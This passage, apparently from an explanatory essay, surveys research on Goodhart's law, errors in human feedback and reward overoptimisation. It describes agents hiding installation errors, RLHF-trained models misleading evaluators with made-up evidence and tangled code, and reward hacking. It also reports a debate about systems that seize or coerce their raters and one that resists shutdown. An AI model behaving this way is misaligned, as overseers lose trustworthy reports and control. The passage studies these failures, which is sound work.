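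The agent has a reason not to maximise the proxy if it believes that doing so would turn out worse than some default policy. This can be true only if the proxy overrates the optimised policy, relative to the default, by more than the gain in proxy value. The belief therefore rules out every error pattern without such an overestimate, including any allowed pattern with its signs reversed. The more the agent can raise the proxy, the larger the overestimate has to be.

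Several people who replied to Armstrong thought his U′ was cheating. If the proxy is GDP and the true goal is human flourishing, then U′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody wants. It stays correlated with GDP under optimisation only because GDP is part of its definition. One reply proposed revising the law to say that we should expect a correlation among ordinary cases to break in extreme ones unless we have some other good reason to expect it to hold. For example, there is a good reason for an object's mass to track its number of protons and neutrons, and that correlation holds far beyond ordinary cases, though not for black holes.

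Armstrong answered that our expectation of harm must therefore come from something we know about human values, and that this needs explaining. The omitted-features model offers an explanation. People value many things that compete for resources, and today's world already contains a fair amount of most of them, so a large shift towards a few of them will probably lose more value than it gains.

When this is not the case, the curve can look different. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Wahi summarises, studied methods that optimise a model's answers without retraining it. Depending on the conditions, true reward could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. In another example, from one of the replies to Armstrong, true utility is x² + y and the proxy is x, so neglecting y matters less relative to the total as x grows.

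### Features that are hard to pull apart

Another objection is that an agent cannot vary each feature freely within its budget, as the argument assumes, because it chooses actions and each action affects many features. A builder who opens up a dark flat to get more daylight may also improve the ventilation, which dries the walls. It is often hard to raise one valued feature without raising another, and the more features a proxy includes, the harder it is to raise them all while neglecting those it omits.

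We can add this to Neth's example by supposing that the agent can't push x and y further apart than some distance d. Maximising x then gives:

| Largest possible gap d | Final state (x, y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 1 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 2 | (4.00, 2.00) | 6.00 |
| 3 | (4.15, 1.15) | 5.30 |
| 4 | (4.23, 0.23) | 4.47 |

If the world starts at (3, 3), the proxy does good while d is below 2 and harm once d is above 2. The proxy is the same in every row. Whether it is close enough to true utility depends on how well the agent can separate the features, which a more capable agent can presumably do better. A proxy that is safe today may therefore be unsafe for a later system, unless methods for learning what people value improve fast enough to keep up. The theorems do not address whether agents or these methods will improve faster, which is an empirical question.

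### Changing the proxy

If no fixed proxy is safe, people can change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true utility gained per unit of budget from a small increase in it. At (4, 2), beauty (y) has four times the sensitivity of happiness (x), so people should tell the agent to maximise beauty for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive features improves true utility if the agent wastes nothing and moves only a short way before people update the proxy again. In Neth's example, switching between x and y in small enough steps leads close to the best state.

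The guarantee depends on the assumption that the agent wastes nothing. Without that assumption, the agent could destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, and in the worst case the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that holds every omitted feature constant. From (3, 3), it would raise x to 3.58 and stop, with a true utility of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. Holding the omitted features constant is hard if nobody has a list of them, and it can be undesirable in a changing world. For example, an agent that had to keep trees at a constant height would have to prune them every year.

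Neth objects that updating requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and that if they could do that, they wouldn't need a proxy. He is right about the theorem's requirements, but people can often follow the general idea with less measurement. The buyer has to know that there is damp, but she may know that it now worries her more than daylight without being able to put a number on either.

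### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls chill optimization. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. From (2, 2), this would stop the agent at (4, 2), with three quarters of the possible gain.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimising an imperfect proxy often leads to the decline that this strategy guards against. After (4, 2), the proxy rises by only another 6% while true utility loses seven eighths of what it had gained, so someone who checks only occasionally could easily miss the peak.

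Neth points out further difficulties. True utility may fall from the start, in which case stopping only limits the damage. The effects may also be delayed, as when damp takes a winter to appear. Even if the buyer notices the damp, the cause may be a leak upstairs rather than the renovation. An AI system may also resist being switched off.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent should keep learning what people want while it acts, which their theorem about fixed objectives doesn't rule out. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Before granting the wish, the genie could have asked whether the king meant food as well. The agent can ask such a question before any harm is done, rather than being stopped afterwards. But the agent has to recognise which consequences to ask about, and the person has to be able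 to judge them. For example, a builder who asks a buyer whether he may skip the damp-proofing learns nothing useful if she doesn't know what it does.

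## When are human judgements close to the truth, and when are they far off?

A buyer may misjudge the value of damp-proofing because she doesn't know what it does, because she is tired when the builder asks, or because a salesman has just talked her out of it. These causes need different remedies. A second opinion corrects some errors but repeats others, and optimisation exploits some much more than others.

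### Random noise

Suppose several people rate the same flat. We can write each person's estimate as

H = U + b + n

Here b is the error all raters share about this flat, and n is one rater's own error, which is independent of the other raters' errors and zero on average. If n has a standard deviation of 12 points, the noise in the average of nine ratings is 4 points, and in the average of a hundred it is 1.2. However many people rate the flat, b stays the same.

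Noise is the easiest error to deal with. It doesn't depend on the flat being rated, so no search can find flats that reliably benefit from it. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates still tends to select one that is too high by chance, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but a fresh rating of the winner usually reveals the error.

Majority votes work in a similar way. If each person independently picks the better of two flats 70% of the time, the majority vote of three people is right 78% of the time, and that of nine people 90%. But if a misleading feature of one pair of flats cuts each person's chance of being right to 40%, the majority vote of nine people is right only 27% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose the flat that the typical rater believes is better, even when that belief is wrong.

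### Shared bias

John Wentworth gives everyday examples of shared bias in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it. He also recalls research in which people greatly underestimated how much a long commute would affect their happiness and overestimated the long-run effect of a crippling injury. If the buyer's nine friends all underrate commuting as she does, their average is no better than her own guess.

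A commenter on the same discussion gives an example of people choosing the answer that sounds right. The commenter expects that most people, if asked how much society should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia, would say there is no limit. No health service works that way, because unlimited spending on one child would leave no money for others.

A bias that is the same for every option cancels out when options are compared. If the bias depends on some feature of the options, optimisation will push that feature as far as it can, and the damage depends on how far that is. There is a limit to how much larger a wide-angle lens can make a room look, but a system that took the leukaemia answer literally could spend everything on one patient.

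### Missing information

People can also be free of bias and still be wrong because they saw only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who judges an AI agent from incomplete evidence, such as the log of a software installation. Let s be everything that happened and O(s) the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator considers every course of events s′ that might explain the observation, gives each a probability B(s′ | O(s)), and takes the average of their true utilities:

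H(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · U(s′)

This evaluator knows exactly how good each course of events would be and is unsure only about which one occurred. When comparing two observations, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher H, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic, since real people make other mistakes.

They split the error in two. The *overestimation error* is H − U when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the *underestimation error* is U − H when that is positive and zero otherwise. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these two errors over everything a policy might lead to. Then

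apparent performance = true performance + E⁺ − E⁻

With unlimited comparisons, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) selects the policy with the highest apparent performance. Suppose that this policy is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look the best. The selected policy then has a higher apparent performance than the best one but a lower true performance, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for it. This means that at least one of the following holds:

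- E⁺ is larger. The agent looks better than the best policy partly because the evaluator overrates it more. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.
- E⁻ is smaller. The agent gives up true performance and the evaluator underrates it less. They call this *overjustification*.

This is their main theorem, and it assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive, because it is defined only by the evaluator's errors and the agent's apparent performance. Their everyday example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving how much she worked last week, which leaves no time to plan the coming week.

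### A worked example with hidden errors

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The agent gets 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for installing CUDA, which succeeds half the time. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent loses 5 points, or 6 if it suppresses the error message.

If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. The agent's three sensible policies then compare as follows:

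| Policy | True performance | Apparent performance |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Half the time, this policy produces a failure that is worth −5 but looks like −2, so the evaluator overrates the policy by 1.5 points on average.

The regret is only half a point here, but it can be much larger if the evaluator is more trusting. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is only a 5% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, and a hidden failure loses 95 points instead of 6. The evaluator then values a silent log at −3.75, slightly better than the −4 for a visible failure, so hiding the failure still scores higher, and the regret rises to 45 points.

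With the original point values, hiding errors no longer helps the agent once the evaluator is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. But suspicion can also lower true performance. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the evaluator estimates it at −4.4 because the log is silent. RLHF instead selects an agent that attempts the CUDA installation and shows any errors. Its true performance is −2.5, which is 3.5 points worse than the best policy.

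How suspicious an evaluator should be of a silent log depends on the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true performance would be equal if the evaluator knew the policy and the environment and reasoned perfectly. For example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors would read every silent log as a failure.

More raters don't help if they all read the same log and interpret it the same way. Optimisation is very effective at finding errors they share, because the agent's actions determine what the log contains.

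Designers who know what the evaluator believes can partly correct for those beliefs. In simulations of four cases where standard RLHF chose a wrong policy, accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, but not in the hidden-error example in the table above. In that example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs can't show how differently the evaluator would value the two behaviors.

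### Wrong beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator can watch everything an agent does and still not know what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A person who expects the car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car turns out to be a mediocre driver, following that preference can take it over the edge. A person who expects a mediocre driver prefers the long road. If the car turns out to be an excellent driver, that preference only makes the trip longer.

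The harm from a rater's wrong belief about the agent has a proven limit in a simple setting, where comparisons of single actions are noiseless and the agent follows every preference. If the belief makes the rater misjudge the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The loss can exceed δ because the agent may act on the same misjudgement at every step.

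Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' preferences by first giving them a different impression of the agent's abilities. Designers can therefore at least partly correct this kind of error by telling raters how well the agent is likely to perform. Hiring more raters with the same wrong impression would not correct it.

### Too little time or expertise

Some answers contain all the information a person needs to find the mistake, but finding it takes effort. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people under time pressure miss such mistakes. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), a question with two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer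 science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

Before the models had any training on human feedback, the readers were wrong 42.9% of the time in one version of the experiment and 40.8% in another, compared with 50% for random guessing. The students misjudged 31.3% of the programs. The reading questions were answerable, since their correct answers came from people who had no time limit.

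More raters help here if they check different things. Nine readers, for example, could each check a ninth of the passage. But in a pilot study, the programmers typically wrote two or three simple tests and avoided large or complicated inputs, and nine programmers who all tested this way would miss the same bugs.

Using experts instead of crowdworkers changes the verdicts, but how much it improves them is hard to tell. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. In 2,885 cases, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' in 23.6% of these cases, including 9.2% where the two groups chose opposite winners. If one answer was better in each of those reversals, one group was wrong each time, but the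 data don't show which. The two experts also disagreed with each other on about half of all the comparisons.

These differences largely cancelled out when Jha ranked the six models by their average results, and the experts' verdicts gave the same order as the crowdworkers'. But the six models were fairly far apart, which made their order less likely to change. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, changing the raters would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time. Jha also expects the differences to affect reward models, which learn from individual verdicts, but did not test this.

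### Outputs shaped to persuade

The errors described so far can arise without anyone trying to cause them. Training on human feedback adds a selection effect, which Eli Tyre describes in his discussion with Wentworth. Raters mark down the misrepresentations they notice and reward the rest, so training removes the clumsy ones and keeps the convincing ones.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained two language models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small for 2024, and had people evaluate 250 questions in each task before and after training. For reading, they used two reward models in separate runs. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

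| Task and reward | Evaluators' error before | Error after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training increased the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. In the first row, the evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss after training.

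The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' work. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model's made-up evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, whereas the original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained programming model produced tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, an evaluator wrongly accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% and was easy to recognise as wrong.

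The programming result is partly a product of the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues chose the two easiest tests as the reward because they had seen how their evaluators worked, so the training directly targeted the evaluators' weak point. The reading results are stronger evidence because people commonly train models on such votes and judgements. In a separate run, the researchers trained models on actual correctness, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward therefore caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

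The experiment does not show how much of the new error came from the human judgements and how much from the reward models fitted to them. People judged the arguments without a time limit, yet the model trained on those judgements increased evaluators' errors the most.

Adding raters can make persuasion more effective. Suppose each rater independently approves a wrong answer with the probabilities in the first row of the table. Before training, a majority of three would approve it 37% of the time, slightly less often than one rater would. After training, a majority of three would approve it 72% of the time, compared with 65% for one rater. Better tools for checking answers, such as a debate between two models, may help more than extra votes.

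The percentages were measured on two small models from 2024 and should not be applied to current ones. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, but its arguments for them may be more convincing.

### When disagreement is not error

How often people disagree is only a rough guide to how often they are wrong, but it can be measured without knowing the truth. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons between pairs of AI-written research reports. At least three experts from a group of 16 judged each pair. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. The researchers had deliberately made the pairs difficult by discarding the weaker reports.

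Very different situations could produce this figure of 71.4%:

- One report in every pair is better, and each expert independently recognises it 83% of the time. The disagreement is then noise, and a majority of nine experts would be right 99% of the time.
- One report is obviously better in 43% of the pairs, and in the rest the two are equally good and the experts choose at random. The experts then never make a mistake that matters.
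- The experts share a bias, for example towards longer reports. They could then agree 71.4% of the time and still usually be wrong.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well any model trained on these verdicts can predict them. That limit is correct in the second situation, because nobody can predict a coin toss. In the first, a model that always picked the better report would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much room for improvement there is.

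People may also disagree because they apply different standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists used the same detailed scales and had practised together for 90 minutes, differences between the responses explained only about 27% of the variation in their ratings. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those concerning ADHD.

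The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about whether a response made the limits of AI clear enough. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, and almost always gave a 2 when another gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the response included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

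If one psychiatrist gives a rating of 4 and another gives a 2, both may have applied their own standards accurately. The average, 3, matches neither standard. Adding ratings from a hundred more psychiatrists would give a very precise estimate of the profession's average view, but someone would still have to decide whether that average is the true utility the system should serve.

Some of this disagreement is less serious than it looks. The main statistic that Jafari and colleagues use counts a consistent difference in strictness between raters as disagreement, even though it doesn't affect which response each rater prefers. Some of the disagreement also comes from missing information. The strict psychiatrist pointed out that the risk depends on how isolated the users are and what help they can get, which none of the raters could see.

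*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies questions with several acceptable answers. For example, the answer to when Malaysia became independent could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 questions, mostly about matters of value, with three people per question. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. Training a system towards the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

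However, the participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted more than one answer to about 80% of the questions. The figure therefore shows that people are often content with several answers, but it is not evidence that the answers reflect different cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that. If several answers are about equally good, choosing the wrong one loses little utility, however much people disagree.

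### Slightly wrong or wildly wrong?

Tyre and Wentworth disagree about how inaccurate human ratings can be. Tyre would expect people to lose only some value where a reward model is slightly wrong, while Wentworth thinks ratings are wildly wrong in many situations.

Wentworth's everyday examples don't establish this on their own. Someone who forgets the queues at a theme park will visit too often, but that isn't a catastrophe. Wentworth himself expects mild optimisation of such ratings to produce something like the modern economy, where people are visibly well off but often not very happy.

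Tyre then suggests that a vast number of examples might be enough. If an AI system saw a trillion situations that he would call happy, it would not need to learn his exact idea of happiness, which is vague anyway, as long as the examples showed it every aspect that matters. For example, he wouldn't mind if the system filled the world with happy people who were computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it created beings that acted happy and felt nothing.

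Wentworth largely accepts this. He thinks things might turn out all right if a system pursued the idea of happiness it had learned. But he objects that training on ratings rewards high ratings, not happiness, so whenever the two differ during training, a system that pursues ratings does better. The small everyday biases create many such differences, which steer training towards a system whose goal is the rating process itself.

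Such a system could later produce situations unlike any the raters had judged. It could stage what appears on the raters' cameras and neglect everything else, lock the raters into suits that force them to press the approval button, or fill the database with approvals. The ratings would then be as high as possible, regardless of the true utility.

Tyre objects that raters would severely punish any attempt to seize them during training. Wentworth answers that a system that understood its training would learn only to avoid seizing simulated raters while real raters are watching. Seizing the real raters would still guarantee it a perfect score. Tyre still thinks simpler aversions, such as one to violating people's bodies, might form before the system understands how the ratings work, and might last. He notes that the system would have to generalise from "don't stab people" to respect for bodily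 autonomy, but not all the way to the rating process. By the end he finds Wentworth's argument a good guess about very capable systems, but he expects reality to be strange in ways that neither of them has predicted.

I think those who say the error in human ratings is small and those who say it is large can both be right, because ratings can be slightly wrong about ordinary situations and worthless in situations where the system controls the raters. Researchers still disagree about whether training produces a system that pursues ratings, and whether that system could gain such control. Measuring how well people judge ordinary outputs won't settle either question.

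More accurate raters would reduce the danger. Both agree that raters who knew everything would largely solve this particular problem, because ratings and happiness would no longer diverge during training. Wentworth adds that training would then favour neither goal, so a system might still end up pursuing the ratings.

### Conditions for small and large errors

Several of these conditions can apply at once. For example, a hurried rater who sees only a log that the agent can edit has most of the problems in this table.

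| Condition | Error is likely to be small if | Error is likely to be large if | Do more raters help when it is large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Several people judge independently | One person gives a single hurried rating | Yes |
| Shared beliefs | Raters can check the matter directly | Raters predict or remember feelings, or give the answer that sounds right | Only if the new raters don't share the bias |
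| Information | Raters see everything that affects the value of the outcome | Raters see a log or picture that the agent can shape | Only if some of them see more |
| Knowledge of the agent | Raters know how well it will perform | Raters expect too much or too little of it | Only if the new raters know better |
| Time and skill | Raters can verify the answer | Raters can judge only how convincing it looks | Only if they check different things |
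| Origin of the options | Nobody selected or shaped them for high ratings | Training or search has favoured high ratings | Often not, and a majority vote can make things worse |
| Standards | Raters agree on what counts as good | Raters apply different standards | They reveal the split but don't settle it |
| Control of the rating process | The agent cannot influence the raters or the record | The agent can deceive or coerce the raters, or alter the record | No |

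## How much error is added when a machine learns the human estimate?

A program could score flats badly even if the buyer's own estimates were perfect. It learns from a limited number of her choices, relies on a theory of how she chooses, and may have to score flats unlike any she has judged. All three contribute to the learning error, L − H.

### Fitting scores to choices

Engineers usually fit reward models to choices between pairs of options. The standard formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person picks option i over option j:

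Pr(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r_i − r_j)/τ])

Here r_i and r_j are the scores of the two options and τ is the noise scale. The larger τ is, the closer the choice is to a coin toss. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula.

The buyer valued flats A, B and C at 70, 75 and 35. If her noise scale is 10 points, she picks B over A 62% of the time and A over C 97% of the time. From enough such choices, the program can calculate that B is half a noise unit above A and A is 3.5 units above C, but not that a unit is 10 points. A buyer with estimates half as far apart and a noise scale of 5 points would choose with the same probabilities.

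The zero point is also undetermined, because adding a constant to every score changes no choice. For a language model, people compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. If the buyer always picked the flat she valued more, her choices would reveal the order of the flats but not the size of the gaps between their values.

Sampling error is the easiest part of the learning error to manage. After 100 choices between A and B, the program's estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 2 points, and after 10,000 choices about 0.2. Random slips in the choices make little difference to this pattern. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of 300,000 comparisons, the gains from optimisation still grew with the amount of data roughly as their formula predicts.

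More data doesn't correct the error if the formula assumes the wrong amount of noise. Suppose the buyer takes 30 points off a flat for damp, but finds the signs of damp so hard to read that her noise scale is 60 points. She then picks the dry flat only 62% of the time. A program that assumes a noise scale of 10 concludes that she takes off only 5 points for damp, because it treats her uncertainty about whether a flat is damp as evidence that she cares little about damp. A million more choices would narrow the program's margin of error around 5 points without moving the estimate closer to 30.

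### When the model of the person is wrong

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how wrong the inferred values can be when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. It considers a machine that observes people's actions and infers the reward that makes those actions most probable. The error in the model is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.

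Their first result holds for any assumed model of human behavior and any set of observed actions, as long as actions can vary continuously. There is always a possible person who differs from the model as little as one likes in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the reward parameters the machine learns is more than half the largest possible.

In an example from the paper's appendix, a person chooses a setting from 0 to 1, as on a dial. The machine sees a setting of 0.9 and infers that the person likes high settings. But suppose people who want a setting near 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the model is almost exactly right about them. A setting of 0.9 is still strong evidence that the person wants one near 0.

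The construction puts the quirk at exactly the point the machine happened to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They rule it out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere as the reward parameters vary, at a rate of at least some constant c. Once a rising parameter has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. The dial violates this condition because, as the preferred setting rises from 0, the probability of choosing 0.9 starts very high, drops sharply, and then climbs again.

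If both the person and the model satisfy the condition, then on average

squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually encounters. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a better bound on the error. Since the bound applies to the squared error, though, the error itself may shrink slowly. If c is 1, a divergence of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.14, and reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces this only tenfold.

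Hong and colleagues ran tests in two kinds of game, and in every case a small error in the model of the person led to only a small error in the inferred reward. In a grid world, simulated people chose between a nearby square worth 1 point and a distant goal of unknown value, with lava along the way. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, the machine had to infer the position of a landing pad from how somebody flew. Simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning. Ten real people also played, and they tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways.

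This is encouraging, but in each game the machine had to infer only a single number. People's values have many more parts, which leaves more room for a bias to look like a preference. The condition also fails in some simple problems, including a navigation example from Hong and colleagues. Finally, the bound limits the error in the reward, not the regret. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify a small disagreement between two reward functions.

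### Choosing a model of the person

The guarantee also requires the model to be close to how the person behaves *given her true reward*. Predicting her behaviour well doesn't establish this, because a wrong model and a wrong reward can together predict it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem and proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove it.

The proof compares the lengths of computer programs. Running the planner on the reward function produces the buyer's policy, so no explanation of her behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But a few lines of code can turn the policy into an explanation in which she wants nothing, or one in which she wants to do exactly what she does, so these explanations are among the shortest possible. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so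 any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which she wants the opposite. Taking running time into account doesn't help either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but can't prove, that the explanation people would accept is longer than these. They argue that such an explanation has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to include how strong it is for chocolate, for wine and for each individual. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind.

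The Bradley–Terry formula makes the normative assumption this problem requires by treating every choice of a lower-valued option as random noise. This rules out the explanations in which the buyer wants nothing or wants the opposite of what she chooses, but it also counts all her systematic mistakes as preferences. Other researchers assume a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, and infer its strength along with the person's values.

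We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two reward functions are opposites, and both explain the call. If we could see whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's confidence, we could tell which reward function she has. But we would first have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and this is the pointers problem again.

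### Optimising a learned proxy

A reward model that fits people's choices well can still fail on options unlike those it learned from. The best-known experiments on this are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model's answers against the small models, and scored the results with the large one. Because the large model supplied both the labels and the final scores, these experiments measure only learning error.

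As optimisation increased, the score from the large model first rose and then fell, while the score from the small one kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the true gain:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

The constant α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The gain then peaks at one standard deviation of true reward when d is 2, or n is about 150. It returns to zero when d is 4, which takes about 24 million samples. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up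 to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

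Independent, light-tailed errors would not cause such a decline, so the errors were probably worse for the answers that optimisation favoured. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens because a reward model reduces many qualities to one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may then get the same score, and optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce.

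The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits those results, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of true reward.

More recent experiments show similar failures with current training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes language models trained on scores from lists of written criteria. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model did even worse. On 320 test questions, training turned 141 right answers into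 wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones, while the answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

A single misleading feature can cause this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained with it apologised persistently, and its training collapsed.

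### How true reward can fall without the proxy getting worse

True reward can also decline when the proxy is at least as accurate far from the starting point as near it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this geometrically. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. If we use these frequencies as the policy's coordinates, its expected reward is a linear function of them, so every reward function corresponds to a direction. The available policies fill a region with flat faces and corners. Optimisation moves through this region in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then continues along it.

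Suppose a walker in a fenced field has a true reward equal to how far east she gets, while the proxy measures how far she gets in a direction 30° east of north. The angle between the two directions is 60°, so every 100 metres she walks in the proxy's direction takes her 50 metres further east. Then she reaches a fence that runs 30° west of north and follows it. Every 100 metres along the fence takes her 50 metres further in the proxy's direction but 50 metres back west. The angle between proxy and true reward is still 60°, but the fence has changed which moves are possible.

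In tests on small simulated worlds with randomly generated reward functions, true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of cases. This shows that true reward can fall without unusual outliers. But the percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for reward models trained on people's judgements.

The same geometry shows when to stop optimising. If we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, we should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. For the walker, θ is 60° and sin θ is about 0.87. Her gain falls from 1 to 0.5 per metre at the fence, so she correctly stops there.

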